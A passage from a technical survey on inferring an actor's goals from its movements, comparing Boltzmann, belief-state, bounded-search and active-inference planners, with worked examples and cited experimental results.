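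Inference takes even more computation when the observer must learn continuous reward weights instead of choosing among four goals. In Gleave and Toyer's procedure, the program solves the soft planning problem for the current weights, compares the resulting behaviour with the demonstrations, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats. If this takes 200 rounds, inference in the building example requires 200 × 10,000 = 2 million updates. An equivalent description, for worlds without chance, makes the probability of a whole path proportional to exp(−cost). This requires a normalising sum over all possible paths, which *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies as the main computational challenge of the approach in large or continuous domains. The building is small enough for the soft recursion to compute the sum exactly.

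In worlds with chance, the path formula rewards randomness in outcomes as well as in the actor's choices, which biases the actor toward actions with uncertain and possibly risky results. The "causal" version in Gleave and Toyer's title counts only the randomness of the actor's choices. The two versions agree for an actor who knows the rooms, since that actor faces no chance events. If the actor is unsure of the rooms and so doesn't know what is behind each door, the observer should use the causal version.

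These methods normally return one best reward function, whereas goal inference needs a probability for each goal. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning gives a posterior, but Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that it had worked only in fairly simple environments, such as small, discrete MDPs. With four goals, simple enumeration is enough to compute the probabilities.

### The noticeboard error

The state planner fails when the actor moves to gather information. Suppose the noticeboard hangs beside room 1, and the other three rooms are in the opposite direction along the corridor. The actor wants an object that is in room 3 but doesn't know where it is, so it takes three steps to the board.

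Each of these steps brings the actor one step closer to room 1 and one step further from the other rooms, so it is 2 units worse for the other goals than for object 1. At β = 1, each step multiplies the odds of object 1 over each other object by e², or about 7.4, and three steps multiply them by e⁶, or about 403. Starting from equal priors, the observer becomes 403 / (403 + 3), or 99%, confident in object 1. But the steps are not evidence for that goal, because anyone who didn't know where to look would have taken the same three steps.

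Inferring the precision doesn't help. If the observer starts with equal probabilities for precisions of 0.5, 1 and 2, its confidence in object 1 is still 98.9%. It also assigns a 73% probability to the highest precision, since the walk looks like that of someone heading efficiently to room 1.

The actor now reads the board and walks back three steps. For the state planner, the evidence from the steps back exactly cancels the evidence from the steps out, so all four goals return to a probability of 25%. The observer also updates its estimate of precision, giving 70% probability to the lowest value. It therefore treats the actor as careless, even though the actor walked efficiently throughout, and will learn less from the actor's next actions.

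After the first three steps, an observer who assumes that the actor initially considered all four rooms possible gives each goal a probability of about 25%. If the observer instead assumes that half of all visitors already know the right room, object 1 gets 40% and the others 20% each. Favoring object 1 is reasonable because people who know that their object is in room 1 also walk this way. The first step back from the board then counts against object 1.

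In their 2009 maze experiments, Baker and colleagues found a similar effect with detours. The model with one fixed goal could explain a detour only as noise, and it fitted people's judgements best with a precision of 0.5. The model with a changing goal needed less noise and fitted best with a precision of 2. When participants judged the goal as the path unfolded, their judgements correlated at 0.82 with the fixed-goal model and 0.97 with the changing-goal model. When they had seen the whole path and judged what the actor had wanted earlier, the correlations were 0.57 and 0.95. Both models used the same planner, so the difference came from the set of goals the observer considered.

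The building's observer could borrow the idea of subgoals from the third maze model by adding four hypotheses of the form "first to the board, then to the room". These need only one extra table, of distances to the board, which takes another 10,000 updates. If half of the prior goes to these hypotheses, the result after three steps is again 40% for object 1 and 20% for each of the others. The change takes little extra computation, but the modeller has to know beforehand that the board matters. The model also doesn't distinguish who needs the board, so it would predict that people who already know the room go there too.

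### Planning over belief states

A more general solution is to let the actor plan over belief states. Value iteration works as before, but on a larger table of 15 × 100 belief-and-cell pairs, so 5 actions and 20 sweeps make 150,000 updates per goal. Some updates average over several outcomes, because opening a door can have two results and reading the board can have up to four, one for each possible room. Twenty sweeps are still enough if the program fills in the one-room beliefs first, then the two-room beliefs and so on, because the actor expects any new information to shorten its list of rooms.

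This actor needs no separate reward for information and visits the board whenever doing so saves steps. Someone who tries four rooms in random order enters 1.5 wrong ones on average. If each wrong room adds 8 steps, that makes 12 extra steps, while the detour to the board adds at most 6.

| Boltzmann planner | Updates for one goal | Updates for 4 goals and 3 precisions | Reads the board to find out? |
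|---|---|---|---|
| States, optimal values | 10,000 | 40,000 | No |
| States, soft values | 10,000 | 120,000 | No |
| Belief states, optimal values | 150,000 | 600,000 | Yes |
| Belief states, soft values | 150,000 | 1,800,000 | Yes |

Even the last row requires little computation. The belief-state planner requires much more when the list of beliefs is long or infinite. For their food-truck model, Bayesian theory of mind, Baker and colleagues used approximate solvers that compute values for a limited selection of beliefs. They note that such solvers can handle some problems with millions of states. Their program also scored every combination of belief and desire, which they expect to become intractable in richer settings. They suggest that an observer could instead alternate between inferring desires from a rough guess about beliefs and inferring beliefs from those desires. The number of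 hypotheses per round would then be the sum of the two lists' lengths instead of their product, although errors in the first guess could carry into later rounds.

The belief-state model's high correlations with people's judgements in the first food-truck experiment need some qualification. The 73 scenarios fall into seven types, such as "goes straight to the near truck" or "checks the far spot and comes back". Within a type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios had almost no relation to people's judgements of desires (partial correlation 0.07). A simple rule based on the direction of movement, with ten fitted weights, predicted beliefs about as well as the full model (0.77 against 0.78) but desires much less well (0.62 against 0.91). The researchers had also excluded five scenarios as inconsistent with a rational actor, and these would presumably have been the hardest for the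 model.

The second experiment was a harder test, with three food carts in three places that the participants could not see into. Participants knew that the actor liked Afghan food best, then Burmese, then Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. They had to work out which cart was where from the actor's path alone. In one scenario, the actor looks into the north hall, goes on to the west hall, then returns north and eats there. Most of the 176 participants concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghan cart in the west, an arrangement that explains the path only if the Afghan cart was closed.

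Over 19 such paths, the belief-state model's correlation with people's average judgements was 0.91. A model whose actor knew everything from the start reached 0.63, and the rule based on movement reached 0.61, even with 48 fitted weights. A model whose actor didn't mind walking reached 0.46. This is better evidence for belief-state planning than the first experiment, where the simpler models did almost as well. It also suggests that an observer could use the method to learn where the objects are by watching someone who knows.

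### Inferring a goal from a single glimpse

So far the observer has seen every move. But a camera that covers only one corridor may capture the actor just once, in one cell, with no record of where they came from. The observer then has to add up the probabilities of all the paths through that cell, from every possible starting point.

Earlier work by Lopez-Brau and colleagues did this by rejection sampling. Their program simulated complete journeys to each goal and discarded those that missed the observed cell. Most of them did miss it, so even a 7 × 7 grid with two entrances took over 300,000 simulated journeys per goal. Chandra and colleagues cut this to 10, which is 30,000 times fewer, with a method from computer graphics. A program that renders a scene doesn't follow light from every lamp in the hope that some of it reaches the camera. It starts at the camera and traces the light backwards.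 The goal-inference version works in the same way:

1. It starts at the observed cell and simulates the rest of the journey to the goal.
2. From the same cell it extends the path into the past, favouring previous cells from which an actor with this goal would probably have made the move.
3. After each backward step it stops with a fixed probability, so that it doesn't follow ever less likely histories for ever.
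4. It weights the path to correct for these choices, and for path length, since a glimpse catches any particular moment of a long journey with lower probability.

If possible starting points are rare, the program can also store some forward paths from them and link the backward path to one of these.

The researchers compared the two methods at 10 samples per goal. They measured error as the total variation distance from a run of the new method with 1,000 samples, where 0 means identical probabilities and 1 means no overlap.

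| Task | Rejection sampling | Path tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, actor may start anywhere | 0.159 | 0.054 |
| Grid with locked doors, actor holds no key | 0.409 | 0.108 |
| Stacking letter blocks to spell a word | 0.985 | 0.358 |

The factor of 30,000 compares numbers of samples, not running times, and depends on how many samples the earlier researchers happened to use. An error of 0.358 on the blocks task is also still large. When Chandra and colleagues used 10,000 rejection samples as the reference instead, the gap narrowed. On the locked-door task in the table, the error was 0.672 for rejection sampling and 0.410 for the new method, though that reference may be noisy. The new method had the smaller error in every reported comparison, and rejection sampling on the blocks task sometimes produced no usable sample in 1,000 tries.

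The method's inferences correlated strongly with people's on all three kinds of task, in experiments with 200 participants each. The researchers also applied the method to the food trucks, with planning over belief states. It inferred from one frame of the student walking back past the wall that the student had seen both trucks and liked Mexican food best. The researchers collected no human judgements for that case.

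Path tracing adds little when the observer has all 20 moves, because no part of the path is missing. Its running time still grows in proportion to the number of goals. Faster sampling also does not correct the noticeboard error, because a state planner given one glimpse of the actor in front of the board would again favour object 1.

### How far to trust the Boltzmann model

The Boltzmann model has several advantages. It adds one parameter to the planner, and given the optimal values, inferring it takes almost no computation. The same table of values can be used for every walk in the building. No move has a probability of zero, so a single strange step can't rule out the true goal. The model also fits human judgements in quite different tasks. In a treasure-hunt game, *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* used it to predict how long people would watch another player before acting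 for themselves. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with the behaviour of about 200 participants, roughly as high as the agreement between one half of the participants and the other (0.8).

The main objection is still that the model treats every error as unsystematic noise, so repeated systematic errors quickly distort the inference. If someone always fetches an object by a familiar route that is two steps longer than the best one, then at β = 1 the model makes the wrong turn 7.4 times less probable than the right one. Over five walks, the factor grows to 22,000. The observer will then lower its estimate of precision or look for another goal that explains the route, whether the cause is habit or a limited search budget.

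The fitted precision, β, also tends to reflect whatever else the model leaves out. The best models in the three maze experiments had fitted precisions of 2, 0.5 and 5, respectively. Baker and colleagues attribute the differences to factors such as less noisy paths and a harder task for the participants. β therefore describes the situation at least as much as the person, so an observer can't assume that a value fitted in one building will work in another.

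Nearly all of these correlations are with people's judgements about animated figures or computer-controlled players, whose paths the researchers had designed. They support the Boltzmann model as an account of how people interpret others, but not necessarily of how people act. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility that people assume others plan well even in situations where they don't. That assumption is probably close to the truth for walking to a nearby object, and a Boltzmann planner over belief states seems a sensible default there. In tasks that require long or intricate plans, the model could match human judgements simply because both are wrong about the actor in the same way.

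## Using a planner with a limited search budget

A Boltzmann actor works out the best route and makes errors only when acting, so an observer modeling it must also work out the best route for each candidate goal. If the actor plans only a few steps ahead before moving, the observer can stop after those steps too. A limited budget also explains mistakes differently, since an actor who stops searching too early goes wrong in ways that depend on the goal and the layout of the building.

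### Sequential inverse plan search

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built an observer on this idea. Their algorithm, sequential inverse plan search, is the one that the word-guessing method described earlier extends. Its actor alternates between thinking and moving:

1. The actor draws a search budget at random. The budget is the largest number of nodes (possible future states) that the search may examine. In the experiments it averages 38, and very short and very long searches are both unlikely.
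2. The actor runs an A-star search from its current position. Each node s has a score f(s) = c(s) + h(s), where c(s) is the cost of getting there and h(s) is a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. Ordinary A-star always examines the node with the lowest score next. This version picks a node with probability proportional to exp(−f(s)/γ), where γ sets how random the search is.
3. When the budget runs out, the actor adopts the path to the last node it picked, even if that path stops well short of the goal.
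4. The actor follows the path without error, and thinks again only when the path ends or something unexpected happens.

With γ = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the search is about 22,000 times less likely to pick a node whose score is one step worse. The search is therefore nearly deterministic apart from ties, and most of the actor's mistakes come from a small budget combined with a misleading distance estimate. In the mazes, this estimate is the number of rows plus columns to the goal, without accounting for walls.

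The observer keeps a set of particles, each a guess at the actor's goal and plan so far. When a new move arrives, only particles that have reached the end of their plans, or whose plans don't include the current state, run the search again. The observer then multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of the observed position, given the position the particle predicted. It treats observed positions as slightly noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.25 cells, so a prediction that is one cell off reduces a particle's weight by a factor of about 3,000 relative to a correct one. Without this assumed noise, one wrong prediction would eliminate a particle permanently. When a few particles hold most of the weight, the observer resamples, replacing low-weight particles with copies of high-weight ones.

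Resampling can also drop the true goal too early. The algorithm has optional "rejuvenation" moves to bring it back, which switch a particle to a goal near the actor's current position or replan from about the point where the particle's prediction went wrong. An accept-or-reject rule keeps these changes consistent with the posterior. The researchers needed rejuvenation for very inefficient or failed plans, but found it hard to tune and left it out of the tests of speed and accuracy.

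In the building, ten particles for each of the 4 goals make 40 particles. If each search produces five moves, a particle needs 4 searches to cover the 20 moves, so the observer calls the planner 160 times instead of 800. At 38 nodes per call, that is about 6,100 nodes. The saving hardly matters here, because value iteration needs only 40,000 updates for all four goals. But with the ten doors that can be open or shut, 20 sweeps over 102,400 states take about 41 million updates, while the search may still need only a few thousand nodes, provided the distance estimate remains a good guide.

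The actor in this version sees the full state of the world, so the observer would still make the noticeboard error. A limited search budget and incomplete knowledge are separate constraints, and an observer may need to model both.

### Accuracy and running time

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the algorithm on four tasks. In Taxi, a driver carries a passenger across a grid. In Doors, Keys and Gems, an actor collects single-use keys to reach one of three gems in a maze. Block Words is a version of the word-stacking task with only five possible words. In Intrusion Detection, a hacker carries out a set of attacks on up to ten servers.

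The main baseline was a Boltzmann observer that used value iteration. Three of the tasks have too many states to update every one, so the program updated randomly chosen states, up to 250,000 times. In the table, "search" means sequential inverse plan search, and accuracy is the share of cases in which a method ranked the true goal first after three-quarters of the moves.

| Task | Goals | States | Accuracy: search / Boltzmann | Seconds per move: search / Boltzmann | States visited: search / Boltzmann |
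|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 0.67 / 0.92 | 2.55 / 0.16 | 1,429 / 10,000 |
| Doors, Keys and Gems | 3 | about 10⁵ | 0.74 / 0.33 | 0.86 / 154 | 2,099 / 250,000 |
| Block Words | 5 | about 10⁵ | 0.91 / 0.56 | 4.15 / 63.6 | 2,506 / 250,000 |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | about 10³⁰ | 0.87 / 0.05 | 28.0 / 1,069 | 13,321 / 250,000 |

The running times come from different computers and programming languages, so the number of states visited is a fairer measure. The search method visited between 7 and 119 times fewer states. In Taxi, where the table of values is small, the Boltzmann observer was faster and more accurate.

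The Boltzmann scores in the gem and intrusion tasks are as low as random guessing because the values never converged. They show that value iteration was impractical there, not that the Boltzmann model misdescribes the actors. A second Boltzmann baseline supports this reading. The researchers gave it all the test walks in advance so that it could concentrate its updates on the states that mattered. No real observer could have this information, but with it the Boltzmann model ranked the true goal first more often than the search method did in all four tasks (0.86, 0.80, 0.96 and 1.00).

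However, the search method usually gave the true goal a higher probability. Halfway through the Block Words walks, it gave the right word a probability of 0.83, against 0.29 for the Boltzmann baseline with advance knowledge. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the actor model. If the actor plans with some randomness but then sticks to its plan, a few moves reveal a lot about which plan it chose. The baseline's settings probably contribute too. With a precision of 1, a reward for reaching the goal and a discount of 0.9 per step, even an actor next to the goal is only about 1.2 times as likely to step into it as to step directly away, so any single step gives little evidence about the goal.

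A third method, plan recognition as planning, penalises each goal according to how much longer the actor's route is than the best route to that goal. It was the most accurate overall, but after each move it has to find a new optimal plan from the current position to every goal, which took up to 30 times as long per move as the search method.

### Backtracking and dead ends

The clearest differences appear when the actor plans badly. In one maze, the actor wants the blue gem, which requires two keys. It picks up one key, walks past the other, unlocks a door, and then has to go back for the second key. While the actor is heading for the door, the yellow gem seems the most likely goal. The search-based observer switches to blue once the actor turns round, because going back for the key makes sense only if the actor has just realised it needs it. The Boltzmann observer continues to favour yellow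 because its model assumes that actors often undo their own steps by accident, which makes turning round only weak evidence about the goal.

In another maze, the actor uses its only key on the first door on the way to the blue gem and then can't reach any gem. Every action is now equally useless for every goal, so a Boltzmann observer can't update its estimate and continues to favor the red gem. Plan recognition as planning assigns equal probabilities to all the gems. The search-based observer infers the blue gem, because an actor who wants that gem and plans with a short search guided by distance would often make this mistake. This matters for systems meant to help people, since someone whose plan has just failed is especially likely to need help.

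The same thing could happen in the building if a dead-end corridor four cells long ran up to the back wall of room 3. For a Boltzmann actor, each step into the corridor is equally wasteful whatever the goal, so the observer learns nothing from the detour and leaves all four goals at 25%. A short-sighted actor who wants the object in room 3 has a reason to enter, because walking down the corridor reduces its straight-line distance to the room. If that actor enters half the time, and an actor with any of the other three goals enters 1% of the time, the detour raises the probability of the room 3 goal to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.03), or about 94%.

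To test whether people draw these inferences, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran a pilot study with eight participants (the supplement gives five). They showed the participants ten walks through the gem mazes, six of them inefficient or failed, and had them rate the three goals every six steps. The search method's inferences correlated with the average ratings at 0.89, and those of the Boltzmann baseline with advance knowledge at 0.51. For the walk with the forgotten key, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.80. With so few participants, the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction fits the examples above.

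Five people also solved the tasks themselves. The search method ranked their true goal first in 79% of the gem mazes and 73% of the Block Words problems, well above chance, although nobody had fitted the actor model to these people. Accuracy fell to 43% in Block Words when simulated actors used a crude distance estimate that only counted unmet conditions. Giving the observer the same crude estimate did not help (37%), so the main problem was probably that these actors moved almost at random. Still, an observer whose estimate differs from the actor's will predict the wrong mistakes.

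### Inferring the budget along with the goal

Sequential inverse plan search assumes a distribution of budgets and draws from it. An observer may also want to infer the budget, since some people plan further than others and the same person plans further when more is at stake. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, treat the budget B as a hidden variable and sum over its possible values at each move:

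P(a | s, g, η) = Σ_B P(B | η) × P(a | s, g, B)

Here η describes the budgets that a person or a group of similar people tends to use. The last factor is the policy of an actor who has goal g and stops planning when budget B runs out.

Jacob and colleagues avoid running the planner separately for each possible budget by using anytime algorithms, which improve an answer step by step and can give a usable one whenever they stop. One run up to the largest budget passes through all the smaller ones, so the observer only has to record the policy at each stage. If the largest budget is 100 equal steps, one run takes 100 steps, while separate runs for every budget would take 5,050. The saving is much smaller when budgets are depths of lookahead and each extra level multiplies the work by five, because the deepest search accounts for four-fifths of the total work of separate runs.

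Value iteration can also work as an anytime algorithm. If it starts from rough distance estimates, the values after d sweeps are those of an actor who looks d steps ahead and relies on the estimates beyond that. In the building example, the observer can therefore get the policies for all depths from 1 to 20 from the same 40,000 updates by saving the table after each sweep.

The search budget also explains behaviour that precision can't. In an example from Jacob and colleagues, an actor prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find, but goes for the blue one when the route to the orange star is hard to work out, even though that route isn't any longer. The Boltzmann model depends only on the true values of the actions, which are the same in both cases, so under that model the actor's preferences would have to have changed.

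The researchers tested the method on three problems. In the first, simulated actors with lookahead budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps walked through mazes with five exits, and the observer had to learn how much each exit was worth. The method recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of new moves. A Boltzmann model predicted 20%, and its fitted precision hardly differed between the most and the least far-sighted actors. However, the simulated actors followed the model that the method assumes. The Boltzmann model was also a weak baseline, since choosing one of the four directions at random would be right 25% of the time.

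The language problem used records of 948 games in which a speaker describes one of three colours and a listener has to pick it. The budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about the other player. A speaker who does no such reasoning might call a colour "purple", while one who thinks about the listener might call it "blue" because another purple is on display. Here, modelling the budget barely improved predictions of the intended colour. When the researchers grouped players by skill, 84.0% of predictions were correct, against 83.9% for a Boltzmann model. When they grouped games by difficulty, the budget model did slightly worse (82.7% against 83.5%). Based on the inferred budgets, the weakest players appeared to speak literally all the time, and the stronger ones only some of the time.

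For chess, the budget is the number of positions a player examines in a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations and explores promising moves more often.

| Model of the player, grouped by rating | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Imitation without search | 42.06% |
| Search with a fixed budget of 100 | 43.64% |
| Search with a fitted exploration constant | 43.77% |
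| Search with an inferred budget | 44.17% |

The gain over the next-best model is 0.4 percentage points, and that model varies how widely the player explores, so the comparison does not test Boltzmann noise. The inferred budgets are again plausible, because they rise with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available. These games did not require inferring a goal, since every player wanted to win. The language games did involve inferring an intention, the colour the speaker had in mind, but the budget hardly improved those inferences. The only large gain came in the maze, which had no human players.

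An unknown budget adds little computation if the planner is an anytime algorithm, but the observer must always run it to the largest budget under consideration. In the building, 4 goals and 15 beliefs require 60 planner runs per move. Adding 20 budgets and 3 precisions gives 3,600 combinations, but scoring each one takes only a little arithmetic. Uncertainty is a bigger problem than computation, because every extra unknown gives the observer another way to explain an odd step, and a short lookahead can resemble low precision. Jacob and colleagues estimated budgets for whole groups of chess players from about 75,000 moves. Twenty moves by one person would provide much less evidence, so an observer of a single walk should probably take its budget distribution from earlier data.

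*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) divides the description of an actor into a part that the observer fixes and a part that the observer infers. The observer has to assume something about the planner to learn anything useful from behaviour alone. Most work on inferring rewards assumes perfect rationality. Jarrett and colleagues instead fix the reward and infer how the actor falls short of perfect rationality, using costs on processing information rather than a search budget. In a simulated clinic, one doctor overestimates how much a test reveals, while another reads the tests correctly but needs less evidence to decide. Both diagnose a disease after two positive tests when they should wait for a third. Under ordinary reward inference, both appear to care too little about wrong diagnoses, with almost the same ratio of costs to benefits (2.70 and 2.60, where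 the true ratio is 3.60), whereas the new method distinguishes them. The researchers also applied it to records of 1,737 people in a study of Alzheimer's disease, but they describe the results as an "as-if" interpretation of clinicians' decisions, not an account of how clinicians actually think.

### The problem of deciding how much to think

The actors described so far are resource-bounded rather than resource-rational, because nothing ensures that they spend their budgets well. In sequential inverse plan search, the actor draws its budget from the same distribution whether it faces a trivial choice or one that could lock it out of every room. A resource-rational actor would think longer about the second choice. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best way of thinking, h, as the one that maximises

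E[utility of the result] − E[cost of the thinking]

over all the ways of thinking that the person's brain can carry out. For example, suppose an actor in the corridor could save three steps on average by thinking for ten more seconds. If a step takes a second and time is all that matters, the actor should start walking.

To know that more thought would save three steps, the actor would have to estimate what the search might find and whether that would make still more searching worthwhile. Choosing what to think about is itself a sequential decision problem. Its states are the possible partial plans, its actions are single computations plus the option to stop, and its rewards are a penalty for each computation and the value of the final plan. This problem can be much harder than the original one. If solving it also takes thought, the actor must decide how much thought to give it, and so on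 without end.

Psychologists have studied a small version of this problem using a task in which people's clicks show what they consider as they plan. Participants plan a route of three moves on a map with 17 locations, each with a hidden gain or loss. They can click to reveal these values one at a time, but each click makes them wait three seconds. The map has only eight routes, but the problem of where to click and when to stop has more than four billion states. A computer can still find the optimal strategy, which researchers can compare with people's clicks.

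People came fairly close to this strategy. They mostly explored the path that looked best so far, and they stopped sooner when one path was clearly ahead. When the large gains and losses were all at the far ends of the paths, they looked there first. The optimal strategy predicted clicks better than combinations of simple search rules in seven of eight environments. But people also tended to search forwards from the start even when this had no advantage. Clicking on a map with instant feedback may also differ from planning in one's head, where people have to remember what they have already worked out.

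The simplest way to stop the regress is to value each computation as if the actor had to act immediately afterwards. This needs little calculation, but in the map experiments it generally earned less than the optimal strategy and predicted people's behaviour poorly.

Lieder and Griffiths' more basic reply is that people never solve the optimisation problem in the formula. Evolution, childhood development and experience have mostly solved it already, leaving people with simple rules that work well in familiar situations. Choosing among these rules may take further rules, also learned from experience. An actor in the building who always checks the noticeboard first doesn't need to calculate whether the walk is worthwhile.

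Critics argue that this only moves the difficulty. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, conclude that if finding good rules is intractable for a mind, appealing to evolution leaves evolution with an intractable problem. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of "as if"-explanations*, examined five possible meanings of the claim that people behave "as if" they optimise and found that none removes the problem. When a theory of what people compute turns out to be intractable, van Rooij, Wright and Wareham recommend revising it instead of adding heuristics to explain how people compute it anyway.

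This criticism is strongest against the claim that people's strategies are optimal, which Lieder and Griffiths don't quite make. They accept that evolution and learning have limits too, so they don't expect people's rules to be perfectly resource-rational. These processes may well have found rules that are good enough but not the best. Lieder and Griffiths also present the approach as a method for generating models rather than a finished theory of the mind.

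To predict a resource-rational actor exactly, the observer would have to work out the best way of thinking for each goal, which could take far more computation than finding the best route. That may be reasonable for a small, recurring task, because the observer can solve it once and store the result. For most other tasks, a restricted family of strategies with one or two adjustable numbers is more practical, though it is a cruder account of how people decide when to stop thinking.

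*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent successor to sequential inverse plan search that is simpler still in this respect. A language model writes the description of the environment and the actor, and the system then infers goals, beliefs, rewards and action costs together. The planner works incrementally and estimates how good each action is, but the modelled actor chooses among the actions by the Boltzmann rule. Limited planning mainly saves the observer's time, and Boltzmann noise again accounts for the actor's mistakes. On tasks that included the food trucks and new versions of the gem mazes, the system matched human judgements better than much larger models that reasoned without explicit inverse planning. Because it also handles beliefs, it could in principle avoid the noticeboard error.

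## Using an active-inference planner

An active-inference planner, like the Boltzmann planner over belief states, lets the actor plan around its own uncertainty. It also assigns value to information for its own sake. The observer uses it like any other planner, calling it up to 3,600 times for the 20 moves, but one call can now take anywhere from about a hundred evaluations to many billions, depending on how far ahead the actor looks.

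### Scoring a list of fixed sequences

In the standard scheme, the actor scores complete sequences of actions. In Da Costa and colleagues' account, the modeller supplies a finite list of allowable sequences, and the actor sums the expected free energy over the steps of each one.

With five actions and a horizon of H steps, a complete list has 5^H entries, or 95 trillion for the whole 20-move walk. *On Efficient Computation in Active Inference* (Paul, Sajid and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, in which eight actions over 15 steps produce 35 trillion entries. The modeller can shorten the list by hand, keeping only entries such as "walk to room 1" or "walk to the board, then to room 1". This is risky for an observer, because any route missing from the list has zero probability under every goal, even if a person takes it.

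Later actions in a fixed sequence also can't depend on what the actor finds. Suppose the actor is three steps from the noticeboard and thinks all four rooms are possible. The sequence "walk to the board, walk back, enter room 3" finds the object one time in four, and so does "go straight to room 3", which is six steps shorter. An actor that scores sequences by reward alone therefore never visits the board. The standard active-inference actor may still go there, because an information gain of ln 4 lowers the score it is minimizing. After reading the board, it scores every sequence again with its new belief and ends up in the right room. However, it chose the detour by weighing the extra steps against the amount of information, without considering how many steps the information would save later.

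The standard score also counts the same information more than once. In the one-step example earlier, a cell in front of the board scored 0.22 and a bare stretch of corridor scored 1.61. The standard scheme adds up these scores without updating the actor's belief between planned steps, so three moves in front of the board score 0.66 in total, as if the actor could learn the name of the room three times. The actor would learn nothing from a second reading, so it should score 1.61, like the corridor.

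### The recursion of sophisticated inference

In *Sophisticated Inference*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020) solve both problems by letting the actor predict how its beliefs will change. The name comes from economics, where a sophisticated player has beliefs about beliefs.

Write b for everything the actor knows, including its own cell, and g(b, a) for the expected free energy of the single action a. A fixed sequence of two actions scores

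g(b, a₁) + g(b̄, a₂)

where b̄ is the belief that the actor predicts after the first action, without having observed anything new. Sophisticated inference replaces b̄ with the belief b′ that the actor would hold after each possible observation o, and averages over the observations. It also replaces the fixed second action with the actions that the actor would probably choose once it held b′. Doing the same at every later step gives a recursion:

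G(b, a) = g(b, a) + E[Σₐ′ P(a′ | b′) G(b′, a′)]

P(a′ | b′) ∝ exp(−β G(b′, a′))

E is the average over observations. The first term is the expected free energy of the next action, and the second is the average expected free energy of everything that follows. At the horizon, the second term is zero. (The 2020 article prints the exponential without the minus sign, which Paul and colleagues and later writers put in.)

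One planner call then works as follows:

1. Starting from the current belief, the program tries each of the five actions and predicts what the actor might observe.
2. For each possible observation, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule.
3. It repeats this from every new belief until it reaches the horizon, which produces a tree that branches alternately over actions and observations.
4. It works back from the ends of the tree to the start, averaging over observations and actions and adding the score of each step.

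The tree now includes the plan "read the board, then go to the room it names", because each of the four readings leads to a different belief and a different best action. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) calls this planning closed-loop within the horizon, but its results in the Reactivity Maze task suggest that the advantage doesn't depend on tree search itself.

The recursion has the same form as the Bellman equation behind value iteration, with beliefs in place of states. According to *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026), the earlier guarantee that the recursive scheme maximises reward over any finite horizon holds in the limit where β goes to infinity. This β scales the actor's preferences, so in the limit they outweigh any interest in information. With ordinary preferences, the actor may give up some reward to learn.

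### The arm that only gives information

Friston and colleagues explain the difference with a three-armed slot machine. Either the left or the right arm pays off, and the player doesn't know which. The middle arm pays nothing but shows which of the other two is better. A player who pulls the left or right arm has to stay with it.

To illustrate the recursion, suppose the player has two pulls, and the better arm wins three times out of four and the worse arm once out of four. A win has a penalty of −2, a loss 2, and the middle arm 0. These penalties equal −ln C up to a constant that affects all options equally.

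Every fixed sequence has an expected cost of zero, because a player who commits to an arm in advance picks the better one half the time, so a player who compares fixed sequences by reward alone is indifferent between them. The table shows what happens when the player also values information and foresees the second pull, expecting to choose the better arm then if they know which one it is.

| First pull | Cost | Information gain | Expected free energy of the second pull | Total |
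|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 0 | 0.13 | −0.10 | −0.23 |
| Middle | 0 | 0.69 | −1.00 | −1.69 |

Winning or losing on the left or right arm is weak evidence about which of them is better. The middle arm shows which one is better, an information gain of ln 2 = 0.69. That is enough to make it the best first pull even for a player who looks only one pull ahead, though such a player doesn't take into account that the information will be useful later. Looking two pulls ahead adds the −1.00 from winning three times out of four.

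The recursion averages over later actions, weighted by their Boltzmann probabilities. At β = 1 the player therefore expects to sometimes choose a worse arm, and the second pull is worth only −0.58 after the middle arm. Even so, the probability of choosing the middle arm first rises from 47% for a player who looks one pull ahead to 59% for one who looks two ahead.

A planner over belief states, such as the food-truck model, also pulls the middle arm first, because it takes into account that the second pull will then go better. Friston and colleagues' claim that the game confounds players who follow Bayesian decision theory is therefore true only of players who compare fixed sequences. They themselves note that sophisticated inference becomes planning over belief states when the preferences are sharp enough.

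Another simulation with the same structure places a rat in a T-shaped maze. The cue in the bottom arm is right 95% of the time, each of the 32 trials allows two moves, and after the first couple of trials the food is always on the left. A rat that looks two moves ahead visits the cue with confidence until trial 16, then goes straight for the food. A rat that looks one move ahead also visits the cue, less confidently, and stops at trial 10. The two rats differ more clearly when the cue is slightly unpleasant, with a penalty of 1. The two-move rat still visits it, while the one-move rat sits in the centre of the maze and never gets any food.

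An observer who underestimates how far ahead the actor plans would therefore be unable to explain some detours. The simulations don't show how much of the difference comes from the recursion, because they compare two-move plans with one-move plans rather than a recursive plan with a fixed sequence of the same length.

### Counting the nodes

With five actions, the tree grows fivefold per step, or tenfold if each action can have two outcomes. The table counts the paths from the start of the tree to its ends. Counting the nodes in between as well would increase the total by at most a quarter.

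| Depth | Actions only | For 3,600 calls | Two outcomes per step | For 3,600 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125 | 450,000 | 1,000 | 3.6 million |
| 6 | 15,625 | 56 million | 1 million | 3.6 billion |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 35 billion | 10 billion | 36 trillion |

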